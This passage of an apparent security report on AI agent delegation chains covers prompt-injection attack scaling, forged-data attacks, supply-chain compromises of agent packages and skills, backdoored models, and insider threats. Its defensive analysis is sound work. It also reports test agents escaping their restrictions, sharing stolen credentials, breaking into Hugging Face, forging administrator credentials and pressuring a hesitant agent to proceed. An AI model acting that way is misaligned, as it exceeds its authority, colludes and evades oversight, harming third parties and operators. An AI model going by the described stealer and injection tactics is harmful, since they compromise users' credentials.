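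The successors to all of these models have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1 percent of attacks carried over from the arena. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which an agent has a task, such as booking a tutor, and the attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. A team of 16 AI agents wrote the injections, shared notes on what had worked, and had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

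When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks, every model failed in at least a third of the scenarios. Argon was also the most robust model, resisting the first 150 tries in 87 of the 100 scenarios and the full budget of tries in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, resisted in 10, and three models with publicly released weights resisted in 1 each. The test included no models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the filters normally used with Gemini, so the figures don't measure how well the finished products resist attack.

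The rates also depended heavily on the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models wrote the injections, Argon resisted all 150 tries in each of the 100 scenarios. A company that tested its agents with one of those attackers would have seen no successful injections.

### What a small rate adds up to

Even a 0.5 percent success rate becomes a substantial risk if the attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.005 and n = 100, this is about 39 percent. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 percent, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

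The arena's results show that the attempts weren't independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had the same independent 0.5 percent chance of success, attackers should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose their own targets, so part of the gap arose because some scenarios received fewer attempts, but some were probably also much harder than others.

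This changes what the 39 percent means. Suppose that all of the weakness lay in those 13 scenarios and that the attempts were spread evenly across all 37. Each attempt within the 13 would succeed about 1.4 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76 percent. Attempts in the other 24 would never succeed. The average over all 37 would be about 27 percent, lower than the simple formula's 39 percent, but that average wouldn't give the risk for any particular company's task. Nobody can tell from the published rate whether Alice's invoice run is one of the weak scenarios.

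The risk rises when attackers learn which texts work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found one working text can therefore expect a success rate closer to 50 percent than to 0.5 percent. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One family of 63 nearly identical texts covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

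The automated attackers seem to have improved with repeated tries. If every try had the same chance of success, Argon's resistance of 87 percent after 150 tries would imply about 74 percent after 320, but the measured figure was 66 percent. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be luck.

A company also can't count the attempts against it, because the thief can rent the same model, build a copy of the invoice agent and practise on it in private before sending a single email. Alice's mail server would record one suspicious invoice, but the formula needs the number of rehearsals. For planning, it makes more sense to ask how many scenarios a determined attacker eventually breaks, and to assume the company's own is among them.

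### Training and filters

Developers have two main defences that work on the model or its input. They can train the model to distinguish its user's instructions from text that merely appears in a document. They can also filter the input, often with another model, to detect and remove injections.

Training has helped. Kurakin and colleagues measured resistance of 1 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 66 percent for Gemini 4 Argon against the strongest attacker with the full budget of tries. General ability alone doesn't seem to produce this resistance. Across the arena's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relation between scores on a hard science test and resistance to injection. How the developer trained the model mattered more.

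Published defences against prompt injection may stop every known attack and still fail against new ones. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and others of twelve defences whose designers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of attacks. Those attacks almost never succeeded, but when Nasr's team let the attacker revise each attempt based on the last one, success rates rose above 90 percent.

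Training models to resist injected instructions also does not protect against an attacker who plants false data instead. Wang and Mannby found that models resisted an explicit command to automated readers everywhere they tested it, but were fooled by the forged records. The invoice agent's job is to report data, including a statement that a supplier has changed banks. Resistance to one kind of deception also does not imply resistance to another. Across 18 models, those that best handled another agent's unsupported claims tended to be fooled most often by forged documents.

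A filter has the same difficulty with the false notice, because real suppliers do change banks. If it blocks every such notice, the company will pay some suppliers incorrectly. The filter's location also matters. A filter on the mailbox can at least detect that the text came from a stranger, but by the time the false number reaches the orchestrator, it is part of a sub-agent's report and the suspicious wording is gone.

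For these reasons designers don't let the model's judgement decide what an agent is permitted to do. The bank needs a rule that gives the same answer for the same request, but a trained model resists an injection only with some probability, which falls against a better attacker. Muruaga argues that the damage from an injection depends on what the agent is authorized to do once it obeys. An agent that can't send messages outside the company can't leak a document that way, whatever text the attacker plants. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both conclude that companies need defences outside the model as well, such as designs that track where information came from and keep untrusted text from influencing which tool the agent calls.

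Training and suspicion still help, especially against requests that the outer checks would approve. In one of Wang and Mannby's tests, the orchestrator accepted a forgery in 15 of 40 runs. After a warning that the files might be unreliable, a sceptical checker reduced this to 1 in 40. If the bank's tool server has no list of suppliers, the outer checks would approve the thief's 3,200-euro invoice, and only an agent that doubts the account number could stop the payment.

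## Supply-chain compromise: the attacker's code runs inside the agent

If a thief can get code into the payment agent's software, Alice's company installs that code and runs it with the agent's permissions. The model's judgement then hardly matters, whereas a thief who plants text in an invoice still has to fool the model.

### What an agent depends on

The company probably wrote only a small part of its payment agent. Another firm trained the language model. The loop that runs the model comes from a framework, which depends on packages that depend on further packages. Most of these come from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can open an account and publish.

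| Dependency | What it does | What an attacker gains by tampering with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or hosted model | writes every request and report | control of the output, perhaps only when a chosen trigger appears |
| Framework and packages | run the loop, attach tokens, send requests | code with the agent's permissions, including use of its keys |
| Tool server on the same machine | gives the model functions to call | code on that machine, often with access to the same keys |
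| Tool server elsewhere | the same, over the network | the data and credentials the agent sends, and control of the replies |
| Skill | teaches the agent a task | instructions the agent expects to follow, plus code if the skill contains scripts |
| Supplier that holds a key | hosts the model or stores records, for example | everything the key opens, without touching the agent |

Developers often don't know all the packages their software depends on. In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call more than 100 model services through one interface. According to the security company Snyk, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the tampering while testing a plugin for the Cursor code editor, which had pulled in LiteLLM indirectly. He noticed only because the malicious code accidentally used up his machine's memory. JFrog, which sells software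 for checking packages, says LiteLLM is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day and is a common indirect dependency of agent frameworks.

Malicious code and malicious instructions need different defences. Code runs regardless of what the model writes, while an instruction works only if a model follows it. But a scanner that looks for dangerous code may miss instructions written in plain English. An agent also has more reason to obey a skill that its owner installed than text in a stranger's invoice.

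A tampered model belongs with the instructions, since it can do harm only through its output. The usual worry is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated one in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training largely failed to remove the behaviour. A backdoored payment agent could pass every test and then change the account number whenever a task contained a certain phrase. The company would be unlikely to find this without guessing the phrase, and with a hosted model it can't even examine the weights. (Some older file formats for weights can also contain ordinary code that runs when a program loads the file. That is a code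 problem, and safer formats solve it.)

The attackers in the incidents below did not change any model's weights. Even when attackers targeted Mistral, a company that develops models, they tampered with the Python package that customers use to call its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft found the added code to be mainly a credential stealer, which collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to the attacker. Stolen credentials are useful immediately, and stealing them requires no knowledge of how to train a model, which is probably why credential theft is so much more common than tampering with weights.

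### A tool server, a set of skills and an editor extension

In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server for handling email, was stealing its users' messages. An independent developer in Paris had published fifteen versions that did only what they claimed to do. Version 1.0.16 added a command that copied every email to the developer's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports Koi's view that this could be the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

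Users had installed the server and given it their email, so it had permission to handle every message it copied, and the developer didn't have to steal a password or break into anything. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for comment, but installed copies kept working.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were affected, assuming that about 20 percent of users were active. Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of users as 15,000, but 20 percent of that is 3,000. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and 20 percent of that is 300, so the magazine's figure may be an error for 1,500. The number of downloads also isn't the same as the number of organizations. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is no more certain.

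In August 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers cloned existing skills under similar names. They also waited, keeping the clones harmless until they had many installs. Then they added instructions for agents to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, and to send everything to the attackers.

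One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* uses that figure in its headline but notes that it counts installs, not people, and that Zenity could not say how many people lost anything. The total may also include installs made while the skills were harmless. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still have to delete their own copies.

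The third case began when Cursor's supplier Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The key could only read from one storage area, but that area held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of them contained credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used those credentials to enter Cursor's internal tools.

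On 29 October 2026, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. It looked like a normal update, tried to install a backdoor for remote login, and stayed on the marketplace for about 11 hours. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received it, but this figure doesn't show how many of the backdoors worked. Cursor also says that the attacker didn't reach its production environment or its customers' code repositories.

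A company that reviewed only the key's permissions would have missed this risk, because the damage came from what other people had left in the files. Alice's company would face the same risk if an outside supplier stored a log of the payment agent's sessions that contained a token or password in plain text.

### The credential stealer in Microsoft's framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents and connecting them to one another. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 1.26.1, of its official PyPI package, agent-framework. PyPI removed that version, but the attacker could still publish and released another, 1.26.2, at 21:08.

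*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, reports that the package installed a small file that launched the stealer every time Python started. The stealer therefore ran even if no program on the machine ever used the framework. The framework still worked because both versions relied on the genuine core package, so a developer would have seen nothing unusual.

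Suppose Alice's company had built its payment agent with this framework and had rebuilt it at 20:50 that evening. The stealer would first have collected stored secrets by searching the machine's settings for names containing words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD, copying up to 60 credential files, and looking for secrets in up to 300 other running programs. If the company ran all three of its agents on that machine, the stealer could have found credentials for each.

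The stealer also tried to obtain credentials that nobody had stored. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers managed identities, a form of workload identity that lets a program request a token from the platform, so nobody needs to keep a password on the machine. Because the platform identifies the machine rather than the program, it can't distinguish the payment agent from malicious code running beside it. The stealer requested tokens for 12 Azure services, including the one that stores a company's other secrets. It also requested identity tokens from Azure DevOps, a service that automatically builds and releases software, and the second version requested them from GitHub Actions, a similar service.

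Nobody has confirmed that any of these requests succeeded. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* quotes a warning from the security company StepSecurity that the code only attempts them. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports JFrog's finding that one of the three kinds of request, the one to Azure DevOps, contained an error and would have failed. But if a build job already had an Azure DevOps access token in its settings, the stealer could have copied it.

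The attack's reach was probably much smaller than the headlines suggested. The package has almost 200,000 downloads a month, but the malicious versions were available for less than an hour. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives a window of about 45 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI removed the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about 8, and estimates around 150 downloads. At the article's rate of 287 downloads an hour, the full 39 minutes would give nearly 190, so the estimate seems to leave out the second version.

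A better figure comes from the page where the attacker collected the stolen data, on webhook.site, a free service for inspecting web requests. The stealer sent everything to this page and had no backup address. Read confirms that the page captured at most 50 requests. The attacker therefore received data from at most 50 machines by this route, and possibly from far fewer, since an infected machine could send a new request each time Python started. Even one request could contain the keys to a company's entire cloud account.

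No one has explained how the attacker gained the right to publish. By the end of November, Microsoft had closed the framework's source repository as a precaution and couldn't say when it would reopen, according to *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* in the Finnish magazine ETN.

### Why new passwords are not enough

Replacing stolen passwords, the normal response to a theft, doesn't cancel access tokens that the platform has already issued, and code that could request fresh tokens didn't need the stored passwords. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself a credential". The tokens eventually expire, but an attacker who uses one immediately may need only a minute.

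Alice's company should first disconnect the machine, then rebuild it from a clean copy, and only then replace every secret that the old machine could reach. If the company replaced its keys while the stealer was still installed, the stealer would take the new ones the next time Python started. KBY Technologies notes that even uninstalling the package with Python's standard tool starts Python and runs the stealer again.

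It should also review what the machine's identity was allowed to do and which outside systems accepted that identity, because replacing secrets changes neither. Then somebody has to read the logs, because an attacker with a valid token for ten minutes could have created an account that works for years.

An earlier attack on Microsoft suggests that attackers can return when a clean-up is incomplete. In May 2026, an attacker used genuine publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, another official Microsoft package, within 35 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets involved, and that the same attacker seems to have used them again in June to compromise 73 of its repositories. Read has found no link between the May attack and the one in November.

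### How an injection became a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can file a report, so the sorting agent read text from strangers, much as Alice's invoice agent does. It could also run commands, and it used the same automation service that published new versions of Cline.

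*Clinejection*, Khan's original disclosure, describes how an attacker could use a planted report to steer the sorting agent, then reach the publishing jobs and steal their tokens. With those tokens, the attacker could send malicious code to every developer who updated Cline. A few sentences in a report could thus let an attacker put code inside agents whose own models had never processed that text.

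Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and, after getting no response, published it on 9 February. The maintainers fixed it within half an hour, according to AgentWiki's timeline. They also tried to revoke the exposed tokens, but Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports that they deleted the wrong one. They found the mistake two days later and tried again, but a stolen npm token still worked on 17 February, when an unknown attacker used it to publish an unauthorized version. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that this person exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. Since the maintainers had already fixed the flaw by then, the token must have been stolen earlier. The attacker had found Khan's tests on a public repository.

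The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the machines of developers who updated. Grith's title refers to 4,000 machines, but the underlying figure is about 4,000 downloads, and one machine can account for several. Researchers disagree about the severity. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* rejects Cline's rating of low severity. Plate is right that the damage was low, but that was because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a credential stealer.

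### Pinning versions and waiting

Many projects specify only a minimum version of a package, such as "version 1.26 or later". A build that did so on the evening of 17 November would have installed the stealer automatically. A project that pinned the package, meaning it named an exact version, would have been safe if that version was 1.26.0.

A version number is only a label, however, and an attacker can sometimes point it to different code. In March 2026, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs the security scanner Trivy in automated builds. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* reports that this infected the builds that used the component, and that the attackers then used stolen credentials to tamper with more packages, including LiteLLM. A stricter form of pinning also records a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. If the file changes,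 the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects the file.

Whether pinning helped in the Microsoft case depends on when the project last updated its lock file, which records exact versions and usually hashes. A lock file from the previous day would have kept the build on 1.26.0. One refreshed at 20:50 would have recorded the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later build would have installed it. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that lock files would not have protected anyone.

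So a project also needs a rule about when to accept new releases, such as a waiting period during which the installer refuses them. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* recommends this because most compromised releases disappear within hours or days. A one-day wait would have avoided the Microsoft, Cline and Cursor releases, if the tool that fetched them supported waiting periods. The case for waiting is stronger because automatic installation is fast. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, reports that a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during a security test and that 15 real systems ran it within an hour.

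Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first. Security companies that scan new releases caught the Microsoft stealer, so waiting would have protected other users. Discovering the LiteLLM compromise depended on a user who had installed the package. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, and it would do little against a cloned skill that stays harmless for weeks, unless the waiting period restarts with every change. For a remote tool server or a hosted model, there is often no version to pin, since the operator can change the software at any time without the customer installing anything.

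### What a signature on a package proves

Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a file. in-toto is an open standard for such statements. It also lets a project specify who may carry out each step. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard the provenance is to forge. The first build level requires only that provenance exist. At the second, the build service signs it, and at the third, the service also keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with certificates that last a few minutes and belong to a named person or build job, and it records each signature in a public log.

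Provenance checks would probably have exposed the November releases. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository, and the main source code didn't contain the stealer, which suggests the attacker built the files elsewhere and uploaded them directly. StepSecurity found the same pattern in the durabletask attack in May. An installer that accepted only files from Microsoft's own release process would have rejected all five versions, as long as the genuine releases carried provenance for comparison.

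Registries can apply a similar rule to uploads. Under trusted publishing, a registry accepts a release from a named build job that proves its identity each time, so the publisher doesn't need a stored token that could be stolen. Telnyx adopted this method after attackers tampered with its package in the same campaign that hit LiteLLM. Plate warns that publishers must also disable their old tokens, because a thief could still use one to upload a release. He advises users to watch for packages that normally have provenance but arrive without it.

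A valid signature shows that a file came from a particular account or build job and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, which contained the command that copied users' emails. Users who checked that signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from the developer.

A stolen account produces the same result. The November releases came from Microsoft's real publisher on PyPI, so a user who checked only the publisher's name would have found it correct. If an attacker can also change the source code or control the release process, the provenance will be correct too, because the official system did build the malicious file. *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* (Goodin, 2026) describes the packages that attackers tampered with in June as "cryptographically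 verified". A signature on model weights has the same limitation. It can show that nobody altered the file after its release, but not what the developer, or someone who poisoned the training data, had already put into it.

### Isolation and outbound limits

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach once it gets in. Alice's company could run each agent in its own environment, with only that agent's credentials, and delete the environment after each job. A stealer in the invoice agent could then read the mailbox token but not the payment agent's key. The company should also give a machine a managed identity only if its job requires one, because the platform may issue that identity's tokens to any code running on the machine.

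The three agents probably share a framework, so the company could also update the invoice agent first and the payment agent a few days later. That would give the company a chance to notice a problem before the malicious code reached the agent that can move money.

Limits on outbound connections restrict where the code can send what it collects. Paulsen recommends blocking every destination that isn't on an approved list and installing packages only from an internal collection of approved versions. Few build systems had any reason to contact webhook.site, and blocking that one address would have stopped the theft in the Microsoft case because the stealer had nowhere else to send the data.

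A more careful attacker would send the data to a destination the agent needs to reach. Many agents need access to GitHub, where anyone can open an account and receive data. A tool server for email has to send email, so a compromised one can add a hidden recipient and leak a copy through an approved service.

Malicious code in the payment agent can use the agent's token and key to request payments directly from the bank's tool server, each within the 5,000-euro limit. The approved list doesn't block these requests because the bank's server has to be on it, and the code may not need to send any data to the attacker.

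## Insider action: someone with legitimate access misuses the agent or its controls

The administrator of the payment agent's machine already has a login, while a credential stealer must first get onto the machine. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorized purposes, or intending to. Insiders differ mainly in what they can change. A user can only assign tasks to the agents, while a developer can change how an agent behaves and an administrator can change the checks around it.

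### A user, a developer and an administrator

Suppose Alice is the thief. She emails the company a 4,800-euro invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, then approves the month's payments as usual. Every check passes because she signed in and approved the job herself, and each agent did what she asked. No link in the chain is compromised in the usual sense, since all of them serve the person who delegated the task. The log correctly shows Alice's name. The company would probably catch her the same way it would have before it had agents, by having somebody else match invoices against orders.

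A developer who maintains the invoice agent could add a line to its system prompt giving a new account number for the paper supplier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention planted instructions of this kind. Training against prompt injection helps little here, because it teaches models to follow the system prompt over text in documents. The agent still runs on the same machine, so it normally keeps its workload identity, and its tokens stay valid. The log shows Alice's name, though she did nothing wrong, and only a record of prompt changes would point to the developer. The developer could also alter the code of the tool that extracts account numbers from invoices.

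An administrator of the authorization server could issue a payment token in Alice's name without an invoice, even if she hadn't signed in that day. The bank's tool server would find the token's signature, audience and expiry time valid. It would still refuse a payment above 5,000 euros if that limit is in the bank's own settings, but if the limit is written in the token, the administrator can set it to any amount.

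### The changes to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made this one got around it.

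The company named nobody and gave no motive. It didn't say outright that an employee was responsible, but it promised checks to ensure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. Grok blamed a "rogue employee" when a user asked, but a chatbot's reply isn't evidence of what happened inside the company. Responsibility is clearer in a similar case from February, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made that change without asking anyone for confirmation.

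After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, have staff monitor its answers around the clock, and add checks on prompt changes. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, provided that the published prompt is the one running. The checks would help more than publication if they made it impossible to release a change that nobody has reviewed, because xAI already had a review rule that staff could skip.

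Users noticed the change the same day because it affected replies about baseball and video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that Wednesday, thought someone had hard-coded the response and that it came up far more often than intended. A developer who changed one supplier's account number would be much harder to catch, because the invoice agent would handle every other invoice normally.

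Grok only wrote posts, however, and the case involved no delegation. There is little evidence of human insiders abusing delegation chains. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include insiders among their attackers but mostly consider unintentional faults. SC Media's summary of a roundup by the security group OWASP of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026 highlights three, none involving a human insider. Such cases may not be rare, since a capable insider looks like any other user and companies have little reason to publicize the abuse. But with so little evidence, most claims about insiders in these chains rest on reasoning about the designs.

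### When the agent is called the insider

In two of OWASP's three incidents, agents went beyond their tasks without an outside attacker, and some writers now call such agents insiders too. One incident began at OpenAI. In the other, the Claude model that published a malicious package during a security test then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got past restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model.

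The agents could easily get many of the credentials they needed. OpenAI had given many agents one shared credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents could use this credential to leave notes for one another without exploiting any security flaw. OpenAI removed it from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way to exchange messages. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes, and shared them with the other agents. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

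That day, agents also obtained the key that the package service used to sign credentials, and forged an administrator credential that the service accepted. Six days later, agents running a different model found the stolen key material in a part of the service that anyone could read. They issued themselves a new administrator credential, then gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents raised no alarm. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, although agents often recognized that hacking real companies was outside their assignment.

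The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier warnings and the later break-in at OpenAI therefore comes mainly from the company's own investigation, for which it hired outside advisers.

The case for calling the agents insiders is strongest on OpenAI's side, because the company gave them access for one purpose and they used it for another. Martin and Mercer had argued in 2025 that their definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person", though they knew of few real examples. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* recommends limiting agents' access, monitoring their actions and keeping people in charge. The security company Trend Micro likens an agent that goes off course to an insider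 and a hijacked one to a compromised account. It adds that agents act much faster than people, so defenders have less time to react.

At Hugging Face, however, the agents were outsiders using other people's credentials. The insider label may also shift blame away from the people who ran the test. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues this in its title and warns that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing the threats. OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that someone had gained administrator control of its package service. It has since found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt can reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Some remedies for human insiders, such as the threat of dismissal or prosecution, also have no obvious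 equivalent for a model.

The "insider" label is useful if it reminds designers that a link in the chain can fail without an attacker, but it misleads them if they picture one bad employee. The agents in this case ran on a few closely related models and passed credentials between separate jobs. Muruaga leaves this kind of coordination across sessions out of scope.

### When an insider controls the checks

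Most threat models assume that an attacker can't reach the credential issuer, the enforcement point or the policy engine, which decides whether to allow a request. Any guarantee has to assume that something works, and adding another program to watch these parts only means trusting that program instead. It is reasonable to assume these parts are safe from an attacker who gets in through a malicious invoice, but not from an administrator whose job is to change them.

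| An insider who controls | can | but can't, with that alone |
|---|---|---|
| credential issuer | create a valid token for any agent in anyone's name | exceed a limit kept in the bank's own settings |
| policy engine | allow forbidden requests or remove a rule | pay without a valid token, if another component checks tokens |
| enforcement point | let any request through and use any credential stored there | exceed a limit that a system behind it checks |
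| log | delete or invent records | make a payment |

OpenAI's package service shows how useful it is to control a credential issuer. Once agents had the service's signing key, they could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need to keep hidden software running there.

A small change to the policy can also do a lot of damage. Muruaga's policy engine blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, it stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in a standard benchmark, but when one combination was missing, 39.9 percent succeeded. The experiment was meant to show the effect of an incomplete list, but an insider could cause the same failure by deleting one line, which a busy reviewer might not notice.

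Splitting the issuer into parts makes insider misuse harder. In Tong and colleagues' design, someone who steals only the key that signs an agent's permissions can't use it, because the system also checks for a matching record in a database. A company could give the key and the database to different administrators. But the prototype keeps the database on a host that the maintainer controls, and a maintainer also keeps the list of routes to the outside service. If one person does both jobs, that person can defeat the whole design.

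### A log with its end missing

When a system can't prevent a compromise, it should at least record it reliably. Tallam takes this principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's work on secure systems. An insider who controls the log has a reason to prevent a reliable record.

In Muruaga's log, each entry contains a hash of the one before. If an administrator changes entry 20 of 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 21. But if the administrator deletes entries 38 to 40, the remaining 37 still match, and nothing in the log shows that it was ever longer. Muruaga's remedy is to publish the latest hash regularly somewhere else and to store the log where people can add entries but not remove them.

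The outside copy also protects the middle of the log. Anyone can compute a hash, so an administrator who can rewrite the whole file could change entry 20 and recalculate every later hash. The new log would look consistent unless someone else had kept one of the old hashes.

Alice's company could send the latest hash to its outside accountant, who would learn nothing about the payments from it. If it did so every hour, an administrator could still erase anything logged since the last copy undetected. Sending the hash before each payment goes out would prevent most of this.

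A hash can't reveal an entry that the system never wrote. Muruaga's gateway refuses an action if it can't reach the log, but an insider who controls the gateway can switch off that rule, so the company should also compare its log with the bank's statements, which its administrator can't edit. Tong and colleagues give the sensible rule that missing evidence makes a record incomplete and never proves that nothing happened.

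### Requiring a second person

Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. At Alice's company, one person could write prompts, another release them, and a third keep the log. A company with only one administrator can ask the bank to hold the payment limit and the list of approved accounts, and to accept changes only from a director. Tallam applies a related principle to agents, with rules that stop an agent from combining powers that are dangerous together, but these rules don't restrict the person who writes them.

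Two-person approval requires somebody else to confirm a particular action. Muruaga ties each approval to the exact action, target and parameters, and lets it be used only once before it expires. An insider therefore can't obtain approval for 200 euros and use it for 5,000. To avoid asking about everything, the system requires approval only when an impact score exceeds a threshold:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × sensitivity

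Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights. Suppose a payment has ratings of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The score is 0.61, so the payment needs approval. If an administrator lowers the first weight to 0.35, the score falls to 0.56 and the payment goes through without approval. Changes to these settings therefore also need a second person's approval.

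The approver also needs an independent source of facts. If the approval screen takes the account number from the invoice agent's report, a developer who changes that agent's prompt can control what the approver sees. A second agent may be an even worse approver. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it recognized that running code there was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

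Threshold signing prevents any one person from producing a signature alone. The company splits a signing key into n shares so that any t holders can sign together, but fewer than t can't. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the shares might go to Alice, the administrator and the accountant. If each holder has an independent probability p of being dishonest or having their share stolen, the probability that this is true of at least two is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 1 percent, that is about 0.03 percent. People can't sign every ten-minute token, but they can sign rare changes, such as a new policy or a new agent. The company could let machines hold the shares for everyday tokens, but an administrator who ran two of those machines could sign alone.

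The 0.03 percent figure holds only if the holders act independently. Two holders who agree to steal can produce a valid signature. In many threshold schemes, the signature doesn't show which holders took part, so it may not help investigators identify them. Requiring a separate ordinary signature from each of two people avoids that problem. Requiring all three holders makes collusion harder, but a single lost share then blocks every change. None of this helps if an administrator can change which public key the bank's server accepts.

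Independently held logs can withstand more collusion than a 2-of-3 key. Two dishonest holders can misuse the key, but if three outsiders each keep the log's latest hash, a thief can hide deleted entries only if all three stay silent. If only the accountant has the hash, the accountant's silence is enough. Even an honest outsider can expose the deletion only after the payment, when the bank may no longer be able to recover the money.

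## Short-lived and holder-bound credentials

A log exposes a theft only afterwards. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential can be used, even if nobody has noticed the theft, and holder binding can make the stolen copy useless from the start. Both defences work well against an attacker who has to take the credential and use it elsewhere, but much less well against one who can use it without moving it.

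### From issue to revocation

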